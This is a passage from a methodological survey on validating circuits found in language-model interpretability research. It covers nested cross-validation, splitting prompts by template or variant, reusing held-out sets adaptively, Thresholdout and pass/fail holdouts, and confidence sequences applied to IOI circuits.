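Nested cross-validation evaluates the discovery procedure rather than any one circuit. With five outer folds, it produces five circuits, possibly with different settings, and averages their scores. The circuits' edges can differ considerably. When Rai and colleagues ran discovery on two separate halves of the same kind of prompts, the circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If the circuits were the same size, about 73% of each circuit's edges were also in the other. Circuits from different outer folds would probably overlap more, because any two discovery sets have three quarters of their prompts in common.

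A researcher who wants to publish one circuit can rerun the procedure, including the choice of settings, on all the prompts. The outer average then estimates how well circuits found this way usually perform, though it may be slightly low because each fold's circuit came from only 80% of the data. It is not a test of the refit circuit itself, since no unused prompts remain. If the researcher can generate new prompts, they should score the refit circuit on those, although a three-way split from the start would usually have been simpler.

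Another option is to publish the edges that recur, for instance in at least four of the five circuits. This list is useful because it does not depend on one sample of prompts. But together the edges form a sixth circuit, which has not been scored on any fold and may not work. Suppose a model has two redundant routes to the answer, and the search finds one route in three folds and the other in two. No edge specific to either route appears four times, so the published circuit contains neither route. A circuit made of recurring edges therefore needs its own test on fresh prompts. Publishing the fold circuit with the highest outer score instead would reintroduce selection bias.

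#### The cost, and the choices outside the loop

With S settings, the algorithm needs 5 × (5S + 1) discovery runs. For 20 settings, it needs 505 runs, compared with 20 for a three-way split. ACDC took Senthil Kumar between 3.4 and 5.9 hours per run on two of the smaller models, so 505 runs would take at least 1,700 hours.

EAP and EAP-IG take much less compute here. They score each edge on each prompt and then average over prompts, so researchers can save the individual scores and average them again for every fold. Researchers can also try another circuit size by changing the cutoff, without ranking the edges again. They still have to run the model to evaluate all the circuits, but each run is short.

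The outer folds protect only against bias from choices made inside the loop. If a researcher sees a disappointing average, changes the corrupted prompts and runs everything again, the outer folds become selection data too. Cantrell and colleagues refined their procedure through repeated testing, so they used only half of their sample for development, 2,121 of 4,242 families. They plan to run the procedure once on the other half, after peer review and once their modelling decisions are final.

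### Splitting by prompt, name, template or variant

All of these methods depend on the test prompts being really new. Prompts made from one template with different names are near-copies. If a researcher makes 1,500 IOI prompts from 15 templates and splits them at random, nearly every test prompt will have dozens of counterparts in the discovery set that differ only in names, places and objects. A circuit that depends on the wording of those templates will easily pass the test.

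Near-copies also make the test set less informative than its size suggests. If each template supplies m prompts and a share r of the variation in faithfulness lies between templates, then for estimating performance on other templates, n prompts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With n = 1,500, m = 100 and r = 0.1, this comes to 138 prompts. Generating a million prompts from the same 15 templates would raise it only to about 150. New templates are the only way to learn much more.

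The right split depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Split by | What is new in the test set | What a high test score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Combinations of familiar names and templates | The circuit was not just lucky on the selection prompts |
| Name | Names absent from the other two sets | The circuit works for names that did not influence the search |
| Template | Sentences with different wording and structure | The circuit does not depend on the original templates |
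| Task variant | A changed task, such as three people instead of two | The circuit covers a broader version of the task |

A split by name should also cover the names used in corrupted prompts. The IOI corruption brings in a third name, and if that name comes from the full list, test names will leak into the discovery set. Splitting by template is harder because there are usually few templates. Nested cross-validation helps because 15 templates can be divided into five outer folds of three, with each template used for testing exactly once. The inner folds should also keep all prompts from the same template together. Otherwise the inner scores will favour settings that fit familiar templates well.

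Senthil Kumar split the data by prompt, so the three sets share no clean prompts, but they use the same templates and word lists. The agreement sentences follow three patterns, and the induction prompts draw on 50 words. This design is good for detecting lucky selection because the validation and test sets differ in little besides the specific prompts. It provides much less evidence about how the circuits perform on other kinds of sentences. All 24 IOI circuits passed the sealed test, but performance on harder IOI prompts got worse in three of the four model families.

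Overlap can also come from data that nobody thinks of as part of the split. The controller's perplexity check used its own set of prompts, and in an early pilot run some of them also appeared in the test data. Senthil Kumar excluded that run and added an overlap check to every later run.

### Testing circuits on other versions of a task

Even a random split with fresh prompts cannot show that a dataset contains more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately mixing tasks, including addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. On Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where it did worse than the empty circuit. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit of the same size, found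 on an equal mixture, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

About 98% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits, so it seems to be a combination of two mechanisms rather than one shared mechanism. It would have scored well on a held-out test of the same mixture. But when Rai and colleagues used plain EAP instead of EAP-IG on the same pair of tasks, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding.

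They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, wording or subject matter: seven of IOI, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. In IOI, for example, they added a third person, put the sentence in the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

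For two variants i and j, the shortfall of the circuit found on i is

faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

where both scores come from j's test prompts. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor. To set the floor, they drew two random samples from a variant's test prompts, with replacement, and compared the same circuit's scores on both. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences, then used the larger of the two variants' values. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They applied the test to 136 pairs of variants.

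| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In more than two thirds of the pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other variant, sometimes by a wide margin. On Qwen, a circuit found on entity-binding prompts about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-object prompts scored 0.93 on them. A paper that tested only first-object prompts could report good held-out faithfulness for "entity binding" even if its circuit failed on most of the prompts readers would expect that term to cover.

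Some of these failures may not reflect a different mechanism. The noise floor accounts for variation between samples of test prompts, but not between samples of discovery prompts, which would change the circuit itself. Some discovery runs also seem to have found poor circuits. On GPT-2, the circuit found on three-person IOI prompts scored 0.72 on prompts with a filler sentence, while the circuit found on the filler prompts themselves scored only 0.56. The filler circuit then failed on three-person prompts. This counts as one-way transfer, but a poor filler circuit would explain it just as well.

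The test may also miss some failures because it treats only shortfalls as failures. On Qwen, the eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on first-object prompts, while the first-object circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues count this as successful transfer, but some of the 43 two-way transfers might fail under a rule that also penalised scores above 1.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred as their strongest evidence. In IOI, circuits failed to transfer between names and letters in either direction on all three models, so an accident is unlikely. On GPT-2, the shortfalls were 27 points in one direction and nearly 13 in the other, against a noise floor of 4. Other cases are marginal, such as a shortfall of 5.9 points on Qwen against a floor of 5.3. The median Jaccard similarity between the circuits' edges was 0.45 for the seven pairs, 0.55 for pairs with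 one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with two-way transfer, so edge overlap did not distinguish partial failure from success.

#### Grouping the prompts first

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by mechanism before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they compute every edge's EAP-IG score, mark the edges that account for 99% of the total, and compress this pattern to 20 numbers. They then group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm and run ordinary circuit discovery on each group separately.

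This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, clustering mostly put the two variants into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random grouping produced a visible division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also set the number of groups within each task in advance, which a researcher studying a new task would not know.

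A researcher who groups prompts has to form the groups without the sealed test prompts and decide in advance how to assign each test prompt to a group. In one check, Rai and colleagues gave each held-out prompt the score of whichever circuit did best on it. This can show whether at least one circuit covers the prompt, but as an estimate of faithfulness it reintroduces selection bias, because the circuit for each prompt is chosen after seeing the scores. Rai and colleagues leave how to assign new prompts to groups for future work.

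## Checking many revisions against one held-out set

Most researchers who get a disappointing score on a sealed test set will want to revise the circuit and test it again. If they use the same prompts, the set becomes a reused holdout, and the second score is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

### How held-out prompts wear out

Suppose a circuit scores 0.74 on the held-out prompts. The researcher adds two attention heads and the score rises to 0.79, then removes an MLP and it falls to 0.77, so the researcher keeps the heads and restores the MLP. Both decisions depended on the held-out prompts, even though the researcher never read them. Part of the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 may be specific to these prompts rather than a real improvement. Over enough rounds, such gains can accumulate until the circuit fits the held-out prompts much as it fits the discovery set.

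Revising a circuit after each score on the same held-out set is adaptive analysis, in which the next question depends on earlier answers from the same data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the best of several candidates and running many tests would produce errors even if every test used new data. Ordinary corrections for the number of tests deal with those errors, but they assume that nobody designed the candidates in response to the test data. A researcher who revises after each score breaks that assumption.

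If the researcher writes down all k circuits before drawing the held-out prompts, the errors grow slowly. For scores between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent prompts, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound: the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

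so the error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). With 1,000 prompts and a 5% risk, all 20 scores from a fixed list are within 0.058 of the truth. For a list of 2,000 circuits, the figure is still only 0.075.

When each circuit can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n) instead.

### Combining lucky results

Blum and Hardt show how this happens with an attack on a machine learning competition. The organiser holds n items with hidden yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of every submission. The attacker knows nothing about the items and proceeds as follows.

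1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With n = 1,000 held-out items and k = 400 random lists, the accuracy of each list has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. About 200 of the lists score above 50%, and their average accuracy is about 51.3%. A majority vote of those 200 lists is right on about 64% of the held-out items, while the best single list would have scored only about 55%. On any other items, the majority vote is right half the time.

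The vote scores so well because the lists' errors are mostly unrelated and cancel out, while their slight shared tendency to match the hidden labels adds up. The attacker learned a little about those labels from each score, and the final submission uses all of that information.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, describe a scientist who checks whether each of d measurements correlates with an outcome. None truly does, but each shows a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. The scientist then combines all d measurements, giving each the sign of its observed correlation, and finds a correlation of about √(d/n). Nakkiran and Błasiok regard this as a mistake an honest but careless scientist could make, and note that cross-validation does not prevent it.

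Circuit researchers could easily make the same mistake, because keeping whatever helps is a natural way to improve a circuit. Suppose someone tries 100 small changes to a circuit, such as adding or removing one head, and keeps every change that raises the held-out score. If no change has any real effect, the changes are about equally variable, and their effects simply add, then combining the kept changes will produce an apparent gain of about 5.6 standard errors. The best of 100 circuits fixed in advance would score only about 2.5 standard errors too high, so keeping every apparent improvement more than doubles the inflation in this example. The real figure will differ because effects inside a model do not simply add (the Backup Name Mover Heads are one counterexample).

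### Thresholdout

One remedy is to limit what the researcher can learn from each check. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began this line of work in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) by asking how much data it takes to answer m questions accurately. If the analyst fixes the questions beforehand, the amount grows with ln m. If each question depends on earlier answers, the amount grows in proportion to m when the analyst uses new data for each question, and reusing one dataset with exact answers is no better in the worst case. Adding random noise to every answer reduces the growth to roughly √m.

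The proof uses differential privacy, a property developed to protect people's records. A procedure is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs cannot learn much about individual records, and so cannot overfit a hypothesis to them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced Thresholdout, a method from the same researchers that uses the noise more sparingly. For circuits, the discovery set would serve as the training data. The researcher would have full access to it but could reach the holdout only through a program with a threshold T and a budget B.

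1. The researcher submits a circuit, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than T plus some random noise, the program returns the discovery score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

With T = 0.04, if a circuit scores 0.84 on the discovery set and 0.83 on the holdout, the researcher will usually get back the discovery score, 0.84. The researcher could already compute that number, so they learn only that the two sets roughly agree. If a circuit scores 0.95 on the discovery set and 0.80 on the holdout, the researcher will get back a number near 0.80 and use up one unit of the budget.

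Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the budget runs out. This holds even if the number of circuits is exponential in the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit the discovery set.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data with no pattern to find. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was at least one standard error from zero, with the same sign, in both sets. The analyst then combined up to 500 of these into a classifier. Its true accuracy could only be 50%, but over 100 repeats it averaged above 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

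About 5% of useless attributes, or 500 out of 10,000, pass this filter by luck. Their average correlation on the holdout is only about 0.015, but summing 500 attributes that share this weak correlation gives an expected accuracy of 63%, which explains the figure.

This result is uncomfortable for circuit research because the analyst was trying to be careful. A researcher who keeps only the edges whose effects replicate on held-out prompts may well get a better circuit, but has used those prompts for selection and needs others to score the circuit.

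When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs show that the method can work in practice, but they don't test the formal guarantee because they used Gaussian noise and smaller settings than the proof requires.

That guarantee requires far too much data for most circuit studies. With 20 circuits, a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% risk and a budget of one, the published constants call for about 4.5 million held-out prompts. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) tightened the worst-case bounds for this family of methods, but found that the methods still needed very large samples to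 beat splitting the data into a new piece for each question.

The Guess and Check method lets an analyst propose an estimate and a margin of error by any means, then checks them against the holdout set. It accepts good guesses unchanged, but bad guesses make later margins wider. In the experiments published with the method, it beat data splitting even at modest sample sizes.

### Replying only "pass" or "fail"

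A researcher who wants one good circuit does not need an accurate score for every failed attempt. Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout relies on this. The researcher explores one part of the data freely, proposes a hypothesis, and learns only whether it passed a test on the other part. After a failure, the researcher can explore further and propose another hypothesis. The search ends when one hypothesis has passed, or when a small number chosen beforehand have passed.

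Thresholdout's budget falls when a circuit overfits the discovery set, which may happen often early in a search. The Generic Holdout instead limits the number of passes, so a search can continue through a long run of bad circuits. Nakkiran and Błasiok do not claim that the mathematics is new. Dwork and colleagues had already described SparseValidate, a similar method that limits failures instead of passes.

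To see how many prompts this requires, suppose a researcher wants to claim that a circuit's true score is above 0.80. A script scores the circuit on n held-out prompts and outputs "pass" if the average is at least 0.85. A false pass can happen only if the held-out average exceeds the true score by at least ε = 0.05, and the researcher wants the total chance of this, δ, to be at most 5%.

For one circuit, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a false pass to exp(−2ε²n). (The factor of 2 in Blum and Hardt's bound disappears because only errors in one direction matter.) Therefore

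n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(20) / 0.005 ≈ 599

The formula for a fixed list also applies when the researcher makes up to 20 revisions and stops at the first pass, even though the revisions are adaptive. The researcher makes a new revision only if every earlier circuit has failed, so the replies up to that point are always "fail". The researcher could therefore have produced the same circuits without touching the holdout, by pretending that each one had failed and working out what to try next. The real search goes through this list in order and may stop early.

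So there are only 20 possible circuits, and the held-out prompts had no influence on any of them. The risks add up to at most k · exp(−2ε²n), which gives

n ≥ ln(k/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(400) / 0.005 ≈ 1,198

Testing twenty attempts takes only twice as many held-out prompts as testing one. The researcher can use the discovery set in any way between attempts because it is independent of the held-out set.

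The saving shrinks if the researcher keeps testing circuits after one passes. The second circuit can then depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second circuits, four possible third circuits, and so on. Over 20 rounds this makes 2^20 − 1 possible circuits, or about a million, and the same formula gives about 3,372 prompts.

Returning exact scores greatly increases the number of possible circuits. Even if the script rounds every score to two decimal places, there are 101 possible scores per round and about 101^19 possible circuits by the twentieth round. If the scores are continuous and unrounded, the number of possible scores is unlimited, and the counting argument gives no guarantee.

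| What the researcher learns | Possible circuits | Held-out prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, one circuit | 1 | 599 |
| Pass or fail, up to 20 circuits, stop at the first pass | 20 | 1,198 |
| Pass or fail, up to 20 circuits, stop at the third pass | At most 8,000 | 2,397 |
| Pass or fail, 20 circuits, no stopping rule | About 1 million | 3,372 |
| Scores rounded to two decimals, 20 circuits | About 10^38 | About 18,100 |

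*VERSE* (2026), on optimising the software that surrounds AI agents, uses similar accounting for different kinds of feedback. Reporting whether a version improved reveals at most ln 2 nats per round, while reporting the number of failures on m tasks reveals up to ln(m + 1). A list of which tasks changed reveals up to m · ln 3. With 1,198 prompts, these limits are 0.69, 7.1 and 1,316 nats. The last figure is particularly important for circuit researchers because reading the failed prompts is often the quickest way to find out what is wrong with a circuit. Anyone who reads them should move them to the discovery set and replace them in the held-out set.

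#### Conditions on the calculation

The formula requires a score between 0 and 1 for each prompt. One suitable measure is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer. Normalised faithfulness is unsuitable because it is a ratio of two averages and can exceed 1. The prompts must also be independent draws from the population the claim covers.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, so it often overestimates how many prompts are needed. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, as in the earlier examples, a normal approximation suggests that about 280 prompts are enough to test up to 20 revisions, stopping at the first one that passes.

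A pass supports the claim that the true score is above 0.80, but the passing score is still a biased estimate. A researcher who wants to publish a score needs to measure it on another set of prompts, as Nakkiran and Błasiok also recommend. Because of the margin, a circuit with a true score of 0.85 will fail about half the time, so researchers can count on passing only if the true score is well above 0.85.

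### Typical wear and worst-case wear

No circuit study seems to have used Thresholdout or the Generic Holdout. Senthil Kumar's condensation method comes close unintentionally. As published, its controller used the validation examples only to decide whether to keep or undo each cut, so later steps depended on them only through yes-or-no answers. For the median run, with 32 decisions on 2,000 examples, the counting argument guarantees only that the validation accuracy was at most 0.08 too high. The real inflation was probably much smaller, since 91 of the 96 circuits passed the sealed test and the other five narrowly missed.

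Competition data also suggest that ordinary users overfit a reused test set less than the worst case allows, though the record is mixed. Dwork and colleagues report that competitions on Kaggle, a company that hosts them, often show significant overfitting when organisers compare scores on the reused test set with scores on an unused one. But Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting, since the two sets of scores differed by about as much as chance would produce.

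Blum and Hardt's explanation comes from their mechanism, the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores can clearly improve only so many times, so the replies carry little information however many submissions there are. Competitors who ignore small differences are, in effect, following the same rule. A circuit researcher could follow it informally by disregarding any change in the held-out score smaller than one or two standard errors. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder's formal guarantee would require a million samples to keep the error to 0.01. It also notes that someone with unlimited accounts could get around the mechanism by using a new account for each submission. Several teams revising circuits against the same public holdout could accidentally cause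 a similar problem if each counted only its own attempts.

AI agents that run experiments may overfit more readily. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) suggests that ordinary research overfits so little because the strategies it finds can be described briefly, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation data. In the paper's test, one agent searches using a validation set, then passes a short prompt to a second agent that has only the training data. If the second agent does as well as the first, the strategy cannot have depended on much detail from the validation set. But giving the same agents direct access to the validation data could steer them into overfitting.

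Sun and colleagues measured the errors in a long automated search. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and the search kept a change only if it improved performance on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Across 30 runs without statistical control, 75 of the accepted changes, nearly a fifth, brought no improvement on 50,000 unused examples. The fixed set overstated the final programs' gains by only 0.43 percentage points on average, compared with a real gain of 7.04 points.

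The paper's own method, REUSE, returns only which change it accepted, if any, and sets its standard of evidence by counting the possible histories of decisions. It made no false acceptances in 30 runs and achieved almost the same real gain, 7.02 points. A simpler correction, which divided the 5% risk equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false acceptances but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it allocates much more of the risk to the early rounds, when large improvements are still available. Since both methods avoided false acceptances, the experiment supports allocating more of the risk to early rounds more clearly than it shows a need to count histories.

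The false acceptances did little harm to the final classifiers, but they would matter more in circuit research because researchers often explain why a revision helped, for instance by giving the new head a role in the mechanism. If a fifth of the revisions did nothing, some of those explanations would describe noise, even if the circuit's overall score were nearly accurate.

### Fresh prompts for every revision

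For tasks built from templates, researchers can avoid reusing held-out prompts. A program that generates IOI sentences can quickly produce a new held-out set for each revision. The researcher fixes the circuit, generates the prompts, scores the circuit, and never uses those prompts as held-out data again. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes the same order for software agents that modify themselves, and its guarantee likewise holds only if each candidate is frozen before the new sample is collected.

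The researcher can then see exact scores and even read the failed prompts, because the next circuit will be tested on different ones. Testing twenty revisions on 1,198 prompts each takes about 24,000 prompts. This is more than the pass/fail methods require, but running them on a small model like GPT-2 doesn't take much compute.

The highest of the 20 scores is still subject to the winner's curse, even if each revision is tested on fresh prompts. Using 1,198 prompts per revision already allows for 20 chances of a false pass, but to report an unbiased score for the chosen circuit, the researcher should test it on one more set drawn after the choice.

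A more serious limit is that all these prompts come from the same generator. The researcher can still overfit the generator by adapting the circuit to its templates, its list of names, or its way of making corrupted prompts. New prompts from the generator will not reveal this overfitting because they share the same features.

With the earlier figures (a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts, a tenth of the variance between templates, and 15 templates), the average score has a standard error of about 0.024 as an estimate for IOI sentences in general, however many prompts the researcher draws. If 20 versions of a circuit are equally good in general but each happens to suit different templates, the highest score will be about 0.046 too high.

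Changing the prompt generator is riskier still. If a researcher sees a circuit fail on one template and drops that template as unnatural, every later score will rise. The decision may be justified, but it narrows the task that the circuit explains, and fresh prompts from the new generator will not include the kind of sentences on which the circuit failed.

Researchers can reduce these problems by holding out part of the generator as well as the prompts. They might use ten templates while revising and keep five for the end, or ask a colleague to write new ones after the circuit is final. Five templates give only a rough estimate, so the final test should include as many as possible. A researcher who revises the circuit again after seeing those results will need new templates, and writing templates takes much longer than generating prompts.

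## Confidence intervals that stay valid under repeated checking

Even with a fixed circuit and new prompts, a researcher can inflate the result by choosing when to stop scoring. This can happen if they look at the result after each batch of prompts before deciding whether to score another.

### Why watching the score breaks an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of samples, but only if the researcher chose the sample size before seeing any data. Suppose a circuit's true faithfulness is 0.80, and a researcher scores prompts in batches of 100, up to 2,000, computing an interval from all the prompts so far after every batch. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the averages are roughly normal, the chance that at least one of the 20 intervals misses it is about 25%. This is lower than the 64% for 20 independent samples because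 successive averages share most of their prompts. A researcher who stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 0.80 will falsely conclude that the circuit's faithfulness exceeds 0.80 about one time in eight.

Checking more often makes a false positive more likely. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that a false positive is certain to occur eventually if the sample size has no upper limit.

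### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that all of them contain the true value at once with a stated probability. If θ is the true value, C_n the interval after n samples and δ the accepted risk of error, then

P(θ is in C_n for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

If every interval in the series contains the true value, so does the one at which the researcher stops, whatever the reason for stopping. The intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones to achieve this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a version that is at most twice as wide as ordinary intervals over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

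*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) brought confidence sequences to interpretability. The first step is to define the target θ, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For a circuit, this means stating which prompts the claim covers, which signals the experimenter replaces, and what replaces them. Two researchers who use different corrupted prompts are estimating different targets, even if both call the result faithfulness.

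The simplest sequence extends Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error at one sample size, by giving each sample size its own share of the risk:

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ. The interval after n samples is the average score plus or minus

b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n)

At 95% confidence and 2,000 samples, this gives ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 from Hoeffding's inequality when the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand. Much of the extra width comes from allowing a check after every prompt. A researcher who commits to 20 checks and divides the 5% risk of error equally among them would get ±0.041.

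### Betting against a candidate value

Hoeffding intervals are needlessly wide when a circuit scores close to 1 on nearly every prompt. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives narrower intervals by turning estimation into a series of bets.

For each candidate value m, an imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score Y_t will be above or below m. After n scores, the bettor has

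K_n(m) = (1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where λ_t is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the bettor's money has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. This last fact is called Ville's inequality. With δ = 0.05, the method therefore rules out any candidate against which the bettor has turned one unit into 20. The candidates that remain form the interval.

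Suppose a circuit scores 0.972 on every prompt, and the bettor bets against the candidate value 0.90 with λ = 0.5, the largest bet that Asiaee allows. Each prompt multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 1.036, so a starting amount of 1 passes 20 after 85 prompts. Real scores vary and the bettor needs a few rounds to learn how to bet, so the actual number of prompts will usually be somewhat higher.

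Like the pass/fail holdout, both methods need a score with known limits on each prompt, which rules out normalised faithfulness. A researcher who wants to show that faithfulness is at least 0.85 can instead take the circuit's logit difference on each prompt and subtract both 0.85 times the full model's and 0.15 times the empty circuit's. The average result is at least zero exactly when faithfulness is at least 0.85, provided the full model outperforms the empty circuit. Logit differences have no fixed limits, so the researcher would still have to clip extreme values, which slightly changes the quantity being estimated, or use the large-sample approximation in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021).

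### Certifying IOI circuits

Asiaee tested both sequences on circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The score was patching recovery. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt but restores the circuit's heads to their values from the clean prompt. Recovery is the fraction of the lost logit difference that this brings back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Asiaee clipped each prompt's result to between 0 and 1, then counted the samples needed for the lower end of the 95% interval to reach a threshold, up to a limit of 2,000 samples.

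| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | Over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | Over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

Certifying the 13-head circuit at 0.90 took 102 samples with the betting method and 1,875 with Hoeffding. Certifying it at 0.95 with Hoeffding would have taken roughly 25,000. Each sample requires running the model, so the difference is only a matter of convenience for a small model but could determine whether anyone runs the check on a large one.

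The 3-head circuit, which consists of Name Mover Heads, passed almost as quickly as the 13-head one. Restoring these heads' clean values recovers the answer but doesn't explain how the model worked out which name to copy, and Wang and colleagues meant their 26-head circuit mostly to explain that. The certificate shows that a circuit's average recovery is high but does not identify the right circuit. A researcher who kept the smallest circuit certified at 0.90 would therefore choose the least complete explanation in the table.

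Recovery is also a less strict test than faithfulness, because components outside the circuit keep running and can respond to the restored heads, whereas a faithfulness test ablates them. Clipping makes it less strict still by counting any score above 1 as 1, so a circuit that omits the Negative Name Mover Heads may not be penalized for outperforming the model on the task.

To test whether one circuit beats another, a researcher should score both on the same prompts and build a confidence sequence for the difference, which usually varies less than either score. Asiaee did this for two simplified versions of an image classifier. The estimated difference was about 3 percentage points, with a margin of 6.7 points using the Hoeffding method and 1.6 points using the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

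### How the result depends on the intervention

The image classifier was a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer in several ways, for example by keeping 256 of the 512 units. The test takes two images, swaps the values of some kept units between them, makes the matching swap in the original network, and checks whether both networks predict the same digit. Fidelity is the share of trials on which they agree.

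When the test swapped each unit with probability 0.1, several simplified networks passed the 0.90 threshold. The best 256-unit network, which kept the units whose values varied most, had a fidelity of 0.990 and passed after 64 samples with betting. When the swap probability rose to 0.5, the same network's fidelity fell to 0.689, and no simplified network reached 0.90. A researcher who reported only the mild test could therefore call the network certified, and the statistics would be correct. But the mild test was easy to pass, since even a network that kept 256 randomly chosen units passed it after 249 samples.

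The choice of metric also mattered more under severe swaps. At swap probabilities of 0.2 or less, the intervals for three measures of disagreement overlapped. At 0.5, Asiaee found a fidelity of 0.674 when counting changed predictions and 0.578 when using a clipped KL divergence, and the two intervals did not overlap. More samples cannot remove this difference, because the two metrics measure different things.

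Asiaee also ran each condition 500 times to measure how often the intervals contained the true value. In the harshest condition, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand.

| Nominal level | Coverage with betting, under repeated checking | Coverage with Hoeffding, under repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| 95% | 0.966 | 1.000 |
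| 99% | 0.992 | 1.000 |

Coverage for the betting intervals ranged from 0.930 to 1.000, with the lowest figure at the 90% level, and every condition met its target. These runs used one simplified MNIST network and no IOI circuit. The theorem does not depend on the model, so the runs mainly confirm that the code works and show how much wider than necessary the Hoeffding intervals are.

### Hunting for failures without changing the target

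A tester who notices that a circuit fails on one kind of prompt will want to try more of them. If they simply average all the scores, the extra failures drag the result down, and it no longer estimates the declared target. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each score by

target probability of the draw / actual probability of the draw

Suppose the target distribution gives 15 IOI templates equal probability, and a circuit scores 0.40 on one template and 0.90 on each of the others. Its true average is 0.867. The tester draws 70% of prompts from the target distribution and the other 30% from the suspect template, the one scoring 0.40. That template then supplies about 35% of the prompts, and the expected plain average falls to 0.727. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights that template's scores by 0.19 and the others by 1.43, which brings the expected average back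 to 0.867.

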